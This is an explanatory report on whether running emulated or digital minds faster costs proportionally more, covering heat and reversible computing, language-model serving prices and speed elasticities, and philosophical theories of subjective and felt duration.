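According to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards*, chip makers began limiting clock speeds to about three gigahertz around 2005 because faster chips produced heat too quickly and burned up. Good commercial processors have since reached only about five gigahertz. A faster clock can therefore provide only a small part of a thousandfold speedup, and the rest has to come from more processors or a different kind of circuit.

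### Heat in a small space

More processors also produce more heat, even if each operation uses no more energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An emulation that used the same energy per subjective second would give off 20 kilowatts of heat at *k* = 1,000 and 20 megawatts at *k* = 1,000,000. It would use about 175 kilowatt-hours per subjective year at either speed. But at the higher speed, a brain-sized machine (about 1,200 cubic centimetres) would have to shed nearly 17 kilowatts from every cubic centimetre.

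In discussing reversible computing in *The Age of Em*, Hanson quotes an estimate that a nanotechnological machine at maximum output would typically use about 10 watts per cubic centimetre. If cooling could remove no more heat than that, a faster emulation would need a larger machine, and its signals would have farther to travel. If the emulation used as much energy per subjective second as the brain does, cooling and signal delay together would limit the speedup to about *k* = 185,000, in a machine of some 370 litres that gives off 3.7 megawatts. Signal delay alone would allow about 1.25 million in a brain-sized machine. With a thousandth of the brain's energy use, the combined limit would be about one million, so Hanson's estimate of the highest speed at which emulations stay cheap to run depends on hardware that uses far less energy than the brain.

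Hanson expects an emulation running at human speed to need far less than 20 watts. Even so, *The Age of Em* describes cities of emulations in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

### Nearly reversible computing

The hardware Hanson has in mind saves energy by not erasing information. As Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit it deletes. Ordinary arithmetic constantly deletes information. A computer that adds 2 and 2, for example, keeps the 4 but no record of whether it came from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, found that a computer could run a calculation, save the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results without deleting them. This doubled the running time,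 but in 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory could make the reversal much quicker.

According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, today's chips give off a few thousand times Landauer's minimum heat per logical operation, and silicon probably can't get below about 100 times. Reversible computing therefore affects the energy needed to run a mind faster mainly on machines much more advanced than today's.

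Reversible computers also give off heat, and more of it when they run faster. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that a computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must produce a minimum amount of heat per operation, proportional to the rate of computation. Running the same parts twice as fast therefore doubles the minimum heat per operation and quadruples the minimum heat per second.

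That seems to rule out near-linear cost, but the owner can buy more parts instead of running the same ones faster. Suppose each part costs *r* dollars a year to rent and performs *f* operations a year, and that the energy and cooling for one operation cost *ef* dollars. Then

cost per operation = *r*/*f* + *ef*

As the parts run faster, the rent per operation falls and the energy cost per operation rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at *f* = √(*r*/*e*). This fits Hanson's expectation that emulations on reversible hardware would spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. To run a mind twice as fast, an owner would rent twice as many parts, still run each at the cheapest rate, and pay twice as much. Earley's limit allows this because the minimum heat per second is proportional to the square of the total computing rate divided by the number of independent parts,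 so doubling both the rate and the number of parts only doubles the heat.

Cost grows faster than speed once the owner cannot divide the work any further and has to run each part faster. The next table shows how the cost per operation would rise on nearly reversible hardware and on conventional chips whose voltage rises in proportion to their clock speed. The figures for conventional chips are only arithmetic, since no real chip could run at 100 times its most economical clock speed.

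| Speed of each part, relative to its cheapest speed | Cost per operation, nearly reversible | Cost per operation, conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 33 |
| 100 | 50 | 3,300 |

Nearly reversible parts can run at double or half the speed at which they are cheapest, and each operation then costs only 25% more. This fits Hanson's suggestion that emulations could change their speed temporarily.

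Large reversible machines would be better at running many minds than at running one mind very fast. A machine's parts fill its volume, but its heat leaves through its surface. By Earley's scaling rules, a reversible machine four times as wide holds 64 times as many parts, each running half as fast, so it computes 32 times as much. A conventional machine scaled up the same way, limited by its surface area, would compute only 16 times as much. Quanta Magazine describes this approach as attractive for AI, since many slow reversible chips could do the work of fewer fast ones with less energy. But a mind's speed depends on how soon each step is finished, so an owner can use slower parts without slowing the mind only by dividing each step among more of them.

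Hanson also expects reversible computing to slow the fall in computing prices from around 2035. Engineers would have to split the gains from better components between performing more operations and performing each one more slowly, so the cost per operation might fall only about half as fast as it otherwise would.

A proposal by James Crutchfield and Kyle Ray, reported in Scientific American, may offer a way around the link between speed and heat. They would store information in the momentum of particles as well as their position. The device must run fast, so that it finishes before its surroundings scramble the information. In simulations, superconducting circuits at liquid-helium temperatures swapped two bits in under 15 nanoseconds. That is fast for this kind of circuit, but a five-gigahertz clock ticks 75 times in 15 nanoseconds. Crutchfield expects energy savings of 1,000-fold or more,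 but Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, warns that such devices are a long way from practical use.

### Would a thousandfold speedup cost far more than 1,000 times as much?

Critics of near-linear cost think that the cost of running a mind rises faster than its speed. They point out that processors become less efficient as their clocks speed up, and that 1,000 processors often can't finish a job in a thousandth of the time one would take, even though one processor can always do the work of 1,000 if it has 1,000 times as long. On this view, a fixed budget would buy more mental life if it were spent on running many copies of a mind on slow, efficient processors than on running one copy on the fastest hardware available.

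Defenders reply that the point about clocks doesn't apply to speed gained by adding processors, since every processor could keep the same clock speed. They also think that emulation is unusually easy to divide among processors. In a data centre with 100,000 processors, each would handle about 860,000 neurons, which leaves plenty of work to spread over more machines. Nerve signals travel slowly and have to cross the tissue between one neuron and another, so a programmer could divide the brain into small cubes, and each cube's machine would exchange signals only with those of the six neighbouring cubes. One defender guesses that a million machines might run an emulation 500,000 times as fast as one machine. Each subjective year would then cost twice as much as on a single machine.

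The disagreement is largely about how much data the processors must exchange. Suppose every processor needed data from the whole brain at every step. Doubling the speed with twice as many processors would then quadruple the traffic, because the same data would have to reach twice as many places in half the time. A network that could carry ten times the original traffic would reach its limit at just over three times the original speed.

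Cutting the brain into cubes is much cheaper, but communication still adds to the cost. With 1,000 times as many machines, each cube is a tenth as wide and has a hundredth of the surface. Each machine therefore sends a hundredth as much data per second of brain time, but it simulates its cube 1,000 times as fast, so its traffic rises tenfold. If communication made up a tenth of the cost at the original speed, and its cost rose in proportion to traffic, a thousandfold speedup would cost about 1,900 times as much. Real brains probably fall between these two patterns, since most connections are local but some neurons have long fibres to distant regions.

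The defenders' case also depends on how many neurons each processor starts with. On hardware like BrainScaleS, which already gives every neuron its own circuit, adding wafers allows a larger network but does not speed up an existing one. The critics' case is strongest if human-speed minds can use slow, efficient chips that are useless for fast minds. But slow chips take longer to do the same work, which adds rent. On the cost model above, the cheapest clock rate is the same for slow and fast minds as long as the fast mind's work can still be divided among more chips.

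## What does speed cost in today's language models?

Companies sell the same language model at different speeds, which allows a limited test of the claim that cost rises almost linearly with speed. Nobody can buy a faster emulation yet. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an English token at about three quarters of a word. To produce a token, the model runs through all its layers, and it must finish that token before it can start the next. It therefore generates text serially, at a speed measured in tokens per second. Reading a prompt is faster because all its tokens are available at the start and the chips can process them together.

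The test needs a measure of how steeply cost rises with speed. Economists would use an elasticity:

elasticity = ln(ratio of costs per hour) / ln(ratio of speeds)

An elasticity of 1 means hourly cost is proportional to speed. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hourly cost. Providers charge per token, and a faster model processes more tokens per hour, so the ratio of hourly prices is the ratio of token prices times the ratio of speeds. If a provider charged the same per token at every speed, the elasticity would be 1. Similarly, if a digital mind's costs were linear, each subjective year would cost the same at every speed.

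### Sharing the weights

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a chip must fetch from memory for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how this limits speed. On a single chip, fetching and arithmetic can overlap, so the time per token is whichever takes longer:

time per token = max(*W*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

Here *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *B* the number of bytes the chip can read per second, *N* the number of weights, *b* the number of requests the chip handles at once and *C* the number of operations it performs per second. Nvidia's H100 chip can read up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second. It would take about 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, so the model could write at most 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user would take about 0.07 milliseconds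 per token, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Providers therefore serve users in batches. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. At a batch size of about 300, an H100 takes as long to do the arithmetic as to read the weights. Up to that size, the formula implies that adding users slows nobody down and that the cost per token falls in proportion to the number of users. Above it, adding users slows everyone down without reducing the cost per token any further.

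In practice, large batches slow their users sooner. Each conversation needs its own cache, a record of the conversation that the chip must read along with the weights for every token. Mistral Large 2's weights take up 244 gigabytes, and its cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 36 gigabytes. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights. A provider can generate text faster by putting fewer users in each batch, but each user must then pay a larger share of the machine's cost.

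### Adding chips

Spreading the weights over several chips lets each chip read a smaller part, but the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that a common procedure for combining results on a machine with eight H100s takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte.

In a simplified version of Erdil's model with *n* chips,

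time per token = 2*St*(√*n* − 1) + *W*/(*nB*)

where *S* is the number of times the chips must combine results and *t* is the delay for one message, about a microsecond. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers with four such exchanges in each, so *S* is 320. With two-byte weights, the formula gives these results for any batch of up to about 300:

| Chips | Communication per token | Reading per token | Tokens per second | Chip time per token, relative to four chips |
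|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 89 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 | 1.15 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | 13.7 |

The elasticity of cost with respect to speed is about 1.25 when going from four chips to eight, which is fairly close to linear, and 2.8 when going from eight to 26. Past 26 chips, the model gets slower as well as more expensive.

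This version assumes that the links between chips can carry unlimited data. With realistic links, cost rises faster than speed even if messages arrive without delay. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and engineers can split a multiplication along three dimensions. If they halve all three, eight chips each do an eighth of the arithmetic but still move a quarter of the data. The geometry is the same as for a brain cut into cubes. When moving data is the bottleneck, eight times as many chips give only four times the speed, an elasticity of 1.5. Erdil credits this observation to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

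Erdil's full model includes both limits, and its cost per token rises very steeply near the top speed. It assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B can be served efficiently with 58 users sharing eight chips, each getting 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving one user at about $219 per million tokens. That is about 170 times the cost per token for twice the speed. Much of the increase comes near the top speed, because sharing the chips among a few users would split the bill and slow the text only slightly.

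The speeds on sale in 2024 were already on the steep part of this curve. Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to the generation speed raised to some power, and finds that a power of about 3 fits the speeds providers offered. A provider serving such customers would increase speed until another 1% added about 3% to the cost per token, and therefore about 4% to the cost per hour, which is an elasticity of about 4.

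### Drafting

A provider can also get more text from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model did, it accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a distribution that corrects for the small model's errors. The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone.

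If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts five at a time, Erdil's formula gives an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one takes per pass, the cycle lasts 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, and text is generated about 2.2 times as fast. For Llama 3.1 405B with two-byte weights, Erdil calculates that drafting raises the efficient speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. That is an elasticity of 1.16, but a provider can make this gain only once.

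### What providers charge for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster versions of their leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $40 per million output tokens and a price of $80 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. At 50 tokens a second, an hour of standard output would cost $7.20. An hour of fast mode at full speed would cost $36, because the user would get 2.5 times as many tokens and pay double for each. The elasticity of hourly cost with respect to speed is therefore ln 5 / ln 2.5, or 1.76. Using the token prices alone would give 0.76, which would make cost appear to rise less than proportionally with speed.

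Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs the same model in a faster configuration, which increases the rate of output rather than shortening the wait for the first token.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Fast mode at twice the standard price and Ultrafast at six times, with a temporary price of three times for its newest models. It gives no speeds. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed with Fast mode (*Fast mode for API Customers*) and up to 14 times, or 750 tokens a second, with Ultrafast (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The table applies the same factors to the newer models, which is an assumption.

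| Model and setting | Speed | Price per token | Price per hour | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | × 2.5 | × 6 | × 15 | 2.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | × 2.5 | × 2 | × 5 | 1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | × 2.5 | × 2 | × 5 | 1.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | × 2.5 (assumed) | × 2 | × 5 | 1.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | × 14 (assumed) | × 6 | × 84 | 1.68 |
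| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, temporary price | × 14 (assumed) | × 3 | × 42 | 1.42 |

On these figures, price clearly rises more than proportionally with speed, though much less steeply than Erdil's curve suggests near its top. The speeds are also maximums, and if fast mode were only twice as fast in ordinary use, its elasticity would be 2.

Generating text faster speeds up a whole task by a smaller factor. Cerebras (2026), the chipmaker whose hardware runs GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode, reports that the model finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, and questions from a difficult exam 6.9 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if the model really generated text 14 times as fast, then about 12% of the standard version's time on the professional tasks must have gone to something other than writing, such as waiting for tools. Working 5.6 times as fast at six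 times the price per token gives an elasticity of about 2.

### Faster hardware

Cerebras reduces the delay in reading weights by making one chip from an entire silicon wafer and putting the memory beside the circuits that use it. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes and can read 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the H100's rate. A large model still needs several wafers, but each holds complete layers, so only intermediate results have to pass between wafers.

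Cerebras hardware runs language models far faster than ordinary services do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second. In May 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median. Cerebras's newer machine, the CS-4, has reached more than 4,400 tokens a second on the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*.

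New hardware can shift the whole cost curve. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that each wafer in the CS-4 gives a user twice as many tokens a second as its predecessor at about the same cost. GPUs have improved too, especially at high speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, a newer Nvidia system, the GB300 NVL72, produces 20 times as much text in total as the H100 when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as much when each gets 120. Tripling the speed therefore reduces the H100's total output by a factor five times as large as the newer system's. An elasticity measured on one generation of chips may be badly wrong for the next.

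### Why a price is not a cost

Providers set prices according to what customers will pay, how much fast capacity they have, and what the service costs to run. When Anthropic launched fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported a price of $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard rate. *Fast mode*, the price list for Anthropic's coding tool, gives the same price for Opus 4.7 but only $50 for Opus 4.8, with the advertised speedup unchanged at 2.5 times. Anthropic may have found a much cheaper way to serve the model or accepted a smaller margin, but the prices alone don't show which.

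OpenAI's temporary price is an even clearer example. On 1 March 2027, the premium for Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra is due to double from three to six times the standard price. This would raise the elasticity in the table from 1.42 to 1.68, even if OpenAI changed nothing about the hardware.

The standard price also covers more than cost, because users are paying partly for an immediate start. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for work that can wait in a queue, and OpenAI takes 30% off some background jobs if it has two hours to finish them and 40% off if it has eight. A digital mind that could tolerate pauses might get a similar discount without running more slowly between them.

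### From language models to emulations

These prices may exaggerate how steeply costs would rise for emulations. A language model is cheap to run at low speed largely because hundreds of users share one set of weights. Running it faster means smaller batches, which reduce that saving. Emulations of different people couldn't share this way, since each would have its own synapses. Even a slow emulation would bear the full cost of reading its own memory, so it would have no such saving to lose by speeding up. Copies of one person could share only until their memories began to differ. A digital mind built like a language model could keep sharing its weights with thousands of others, so today's prices are a better guide to its costs.

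Communication delays could be worse for an emulation than for a language model. In the example with 26 chips, each exchange of results takes about eight microseconds, so an emulation that exchanged results once every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time would be limited to about *k* = 12. But an emulation could send many of its spikes early, whereas a language model has to combine the results of each layer before it can begin the next.

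### Tokens and subjective time

Even an exact cost curve for tokens would not give the price of a subjective year, because tokens per second measure output rather than subjective time. Epoch AI recalls that developers once considered ten tokens a second fast enough, since people read at about that rate. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes 75 times as fast, but that doesn't give it a speedup of *k* = 75, because the old standard was based on reading speed. Comparing the model with a person typing would give a much larger number. Models also differ in how much computation they do per token, and a developer could change the token rate by splitting the same text into longer or shorter tokens.

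There is no agreed way to convert tokens into subjective time, and drafting shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In the earlier example, drafting produced text 2.2 times as fast, but each cycle took 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass. If the large model had experiences and its subjective time depended on the number of tokens, drafting would more than double its subjective speed. If its subjective time depended on the number of passes through the large model, drafting would reduce that speed by a third.

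## What is subjective duration, and can it be compared between minds?

People use "subjective duration" for at least three quantities, and a fast mind might have far more of one without having more of the others. Judged duration is a belief about how much time has passed, and felt duration is how long an experience feels. The third quantity, which Bostrom calls "subjective time" in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, is the amount of experience a mind goes through. This report calls it computed duration, and it is the quantity that *k* multiplies.

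Bostrom wants to know how much weight to give a desire that someone has held for a long time. He divides each life into "point-individuals", brief stretches of consciousness that last, say, one subjective minute, and gives equal weight to those that are alike in every other ethically relevant way. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 goes through 1,000 of them in a minute of clock time. Bostrom says he is not measuring a person's estimate of how much time has passed or, in any straightforward sense, how long an interval feels. He sees no reason to give less weight to the desires people have when they are happy, even though time may seem to pass faster then.

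He does not measure subjective time by counting thoughts either. A meditator who holds one unchanging idea in mind for an hour still lives through an hour of subjective time, because the neurons that sustain the idea stay active. A slow thinker may have as much subjective time as a quick-witted friend and spend more of it on each thought.

Part of the dispute with Mogensen comes from treating felt duration and amount of experience as the same quantity. Mogensen argues that felt duration does not matter in itself to how bad a pain is. Someone could agree and still think that a mind that has a thousand times as much experience can suffer or enjoy a thousand times as much. That view needs its own defence, and Bostrom offers one based on pausing an emulation.

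The choice of quantity also matters for ordinary human lives. Time tends to feel slower when people are in pain and faster when they are enjoying themselves. If felt duration is what counts, an hour of agony outweighs an hour of equally intense pleasure, and Mogensen notes that this could explain why some philosophers think pain is worse than pleasure is good. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) points out that the same reasoning supports pessimism about life in general. Computed duration doesn't have this consequence, since a brain presumably does about as much processing in a painful hour as in a pleasant one.

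Felt duration is hard to study because people easily confuse it with judged duration, though the two do seem to be distinct. Mogensen cites experiments with sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's sense of how fast time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted. Over longer periods, the two were related. In a 1991 study described by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, bored people circling numbers felt that time was dragging but estimated its length as well as anyone else. But the psychologist John Wearden and colleagues warn that people who report "fast time" may only have inferred that time had flown after looking at a clock and finding that it was later than they thought.

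A hummingbird or a fast emulation would presumably find its own pace normal, so asking it whether time was dragging would not help us compare its experience of time with ours. Mogensen instead asks what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and whether the same thing is normally different in other minds. This requires a theory of felt duration, and he examines two.

### Thinking faster than the world moves

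The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain felt duration by comparing the speed of thought with the speed of outside events. In *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (2013), Phillips argues that people perceive how long an event lasts relative to the thinking, remembering and imagining they do during it. If a climber falls for one second and has ten times as many thoughts as usual, the fall seems long. Arstila thinks people notice their increased speed less directly, for instance from how quickly they can shift attention or begin a new action.

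Most of the evidence comes from people who have nearly died. In the 1970s Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed survivors of accidents. Of those who had believed they were about to die, 78% reported a change in the passage of time, nearly always a slowing, and 68% reported faster thoughts. A driver whose car stopped within a few seconds said it had "seemed like five minutes". But Rethink Priorities mentions an unpublished survey of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft, in which only 15 reported that time slowed.

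Survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up, which would be odd if they had only perceived a slow world. Phillips suggests this is because people judge time by two standards, roughly how much thinking they do in a second and roughly how much happens around them in a second. The two normally agree, but when thought speeds up, the world seems slow by the first standard and the mind seems fast by the second.

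Another possibility is that frightening events seem long only in retrospect. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether frightened people see more detail per second, as a slow-motion film would show. They dropped volunteers backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall of 2.49 seconds. Each volunteer wore a forearm display that alternated between a number and its negative image. People can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but above a certain rate the two blend into a uniform glow. The researchers first found the fastest rate at which each volunteer could read the number, then shortened the display's period by six milliseconds.

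Seven of the volunteers also used a stopwatch to reproduce the length of a fall. They gave an average of 2.17 seconds for someone else's fall and 2.96 seconds for their own, which is 36% longer. If their eyesight had sped up by the same proportion, the volunteers should have read about 79% of the digits correctly, but they did no better than a comparison group who took the test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear produces richer memories, which people later mistake for a longer event.

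Phillips replies that faster thinking need not sharpen anyone's eyesight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general speeding up of vision, but not against the speed-of-thought theory. It doesn't confirm that theory either, because nobody measured how fast the volunteers were thinking, and they reproduced the length of their own fall only after landing. The effect of fear is also uncertain. According to *The mind's clock in sport*, a 2026 review, novice skydivers who felt more fear remembered a longer jump, and those who felt more excitement remembered a shorter one. But *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) found that fear didn't change how quickly time seemed to pass.

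The theory has the strange consequence that an emulation's felt duration depends on what it is watching, while its computed duration stays the same. Suppose an emulation running at *k* = 1,000 watches a real mug fall. It has 1,000 times as many thoughts during the fall as a human would, so the fall should feel far longer. If it turns to a virtual room that runs at the same speedup, thoughts and events return to their usual ratio and nothing feels long. Phillips accepts a similar result for an imaginary planet where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth, and thinks its inhabitants' awareness of duration would be identical to ours.

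Mogensen finds the theory plausible for emergencies but thinks it makes felt duration unimportant. If two people have equally intense pains for the same clock time, but one person's thoughts move faster relative to events in the room, he sees no reason why that difference should by itself make that person's pain worse. He thinks people would care about the difference only because someone had persuaded them that felt duration consists in it. Faster thoughts might still make a pain worse, for example by giving the person more time to dread what comes next, but he expects such effects to work by making the pain more intense.

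One might object that pain also sounds unimportant when described purely in terms of neurons. People don't conclude that pain doesn't matter, so perhaps they shouldn't trust their indifference to the relative speed of thought. Mogensen replies that many philosophers deny that pain is just neural activity. The speed-of-thought theory, by contrast, describes felt duration in terms people already know from their own experience, so their reaction to it is harder to dismiss.

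### Frames of experience

The second theory treats experience as something like a film. In the nineteenth century the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that consciousness consists of separate moments, and that people measure time by how quickly one moment follows another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version in which each moment, or frame, feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if the experience of it takes up more frames.

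Mogensen describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues (2020) that supports the idea of frames. People watched a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they occurred within 450 milliseconds of each other. The researchers then showed three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled, but the third did not combine with the second, though only 160 milliseconds separated them. Vision therefore seems to collect information for about 450 milliseconds and then start afresh. If it continuously combined everything from the last 450 milliseconds, the second and third offsets should have interacted too.

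Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. People with slower alpha rhythms are worse at telling apart events that occur close together. Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used weak electric currents to speed up or slow down the rhythm, which lengthened or shortened people's judgements of how long a stimulus lasted. The experiment measured only judgements, so it does not show that felt duration changed. In 2018, White reviewed the case for the existence of frames and found it unpersuasive.

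An emulation would go through the same frames as the original brain, but *k* times as fast. It would therefore have *k* times the felt duration per hour of clock time, whether it was watching a real mug or a virtual one. Felt and computed duration would increase together, so if extra frames turned out not to matter, that would also be a reason to doubt that computed duration matters.

### Flickering lights and animal welfare

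Frames would also make it easier to compare species, if we could measure how quickly different animals go through them. The usual candidate is the critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports measurements for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to about 200 flashes a second. Mogensen gives higher figures for some insects.

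| Animal | Flicker-fusion rate (flashes per second) | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.23 |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Human | about 60 | 1 |
| Common octopus | 72 | 1.2 |
| Domestic chicken | 87 | 1.5 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 | 3.3 to 5.8 |

In a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft used such data to argue that charities may be giving some animals the wrong priority. He measured the value of an experience as its intensity multiplied by its felt duration, so an animal with twice as many subjective moments per minute would suffer twice as much from a minute of equally intense pain. He concluded from flicker rates, reaction times and features of the nervous system that songbirds and honeybees probably have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He estimated a roughly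 70% chance that morally relevant differences between species exist.

Schukraft cautions that the flicker data measure only vision, so they are of little use for animals that live in the dark or rely mainly on hearing or smell. Schukraft adds that an animal's eyes might supply its reflexes with fast information the animal never consciously experiences. In a thesis on visual perception, Haarlem found that flicker thresholds differ substantially between healthy people but stay stable in each person. If the thresholds measured subjective time, some people would experience noticeably more of it than others throughout their lives, and nobody has shown that they do.

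Schukraft supports the moral importance of felt duration with an analogy. Two people may receive the same electric shock, but one may feel much more pain, and the pain matters rather than the strength of the shock. Schukraft suggests that the length of a pain should be treated the same way. Mogensen replies in a forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, that if someone touches a hot stove, it matters how long the burning sensation lasts, not how long the hand stays on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts, so the analogy gives no reason to prefer the sensation's felt duration over its duration in clock time.

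In the same post, Mogensen puts the chance of morally relevant differences at 10% to 30%, well below Schukraft's 70%. He agrees that species may well differ in how they experience time, but doubts whether such differences matter morally.

### Why would more frames make a pain worse?

A defender of the frame theory might say that a frame of pain is the basic unit from which all longer pains are built, so more frames must mean more pain. Mogensen objects that some possible minds may have continuous experience, with no frames. If the whole of such a mind's uninterrupted experience counts as one unit, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. Saying that there are infinitely many units, or none, also prevents sensible comparisons.

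Perhaps more frames make a pain worse by revealing its ups and downs. Some philosophers think that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity, and that a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. Its average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 for someone who feels each level separately, but only 25 for someone whose longer frames blend the two into a steady 5. Mogensen calls it pure conjecture that coarser perception averages pain in this way, and the explanation doesn't work for steady pain. It also doesn't apply to an emulation whose virtual body runs at the same speedup as its brain, because each frame would still blend the same ups and downs.

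Mogensen's other suggestion is that there may be gaps between frames. Experience might flicker on and off too quickly for anyone to notice, with short periods of unconsciousness in between. Let each moment of pain last *x* milliseconds and each gap last *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. If felt time slows because the moments come closer together, while each stays the same length, more of every minute contains pain. The most that this can do is close the gaps completely, so it can multiply the badness of the pain by at most

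(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

Nobody knows how long the moments of pain and the gaps between them really last. If a moment lasts 30 milliseconds and each gap lasts 70, pain normally fills 30% of the time, and closing the gaps makes it at most 3.3 times as bad. Closing the gaps could make pain 1,000 times as bad only if each 30-millisecond moment were normally followed by a gap of about 30 seconds. Mogensen concludes that the model gives little support to the idea that minds running millions of times faster would suffer millions of times more per hour.

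For an emulation, even a factor of 3.3 may be too high. The model assumes that moments of pain stay the same length as they become more frequent, and Mogensen knows of no reason to believe this. An emulation that ran every process 1,000 times faster would shorten the moments to 0.03 milliseconds and the gaps to 0.07 milliseconds. Pain would still fill 30% of each hour, so on this model the speedup would make no difference. When the model does count a pain as worse, it is because pain fills more clock time, so the model is an argument for measuring pain by the clock.

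Readers of the forum post challenged this in several ways. One asked what would happen if each moment of experience had no length. Any number of painful moments would then add up to zero clock time in pain, which seems wrong. Counting the moments would work better, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection, said he would have to think more about it, and compared it to the puzzles about events that are possible but have a probability of zero. The reader thought people measure experience by its length because they assume it is continuous. If some minds had continuous experience and others didn't, the reader doubted that there would be any fact about how to weigh one kind against the other.

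Another reader pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed mostly lengthens the wait between signals, while the signals travel as fast as before. On this view, the wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. This gives the gap model a physical basis in a computer, since a faster clock would shorten the gaps without changing the active moments. But a clock can speed up only until no waits remain, and most of a large speedup would have to come from other changes, such as dividing the work among more processors.

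A third reader identified frames with the smallest possible units of physical time. On that view, a slower mind would have more frames during the same painful experience, so the slower run would be worse. Mogensen replied that each frame of experience could span many units of physical time. Counting psychological frames gives the fast mind more per hour, while counting units of physical time gives both minds the same amount per hour and the slow mind more for the same sequence of experiences.

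### Is there anything to measure?

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, goes further than Mogensen and denies that a stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A two-second event is to Quickly what a one-second event is to Slowly, so the world seems to move faster for Quickly. Lee allows that people could differ in this way. But if both have an equally intense pain for five minutes, the pain feels the same to both at every moment. Lee thinks an extended experience is nothing more than a series of such moments. Slowly might have more thoughts in the meantime and might look back on the pain as longer, but neither fact is part of the pain itself.

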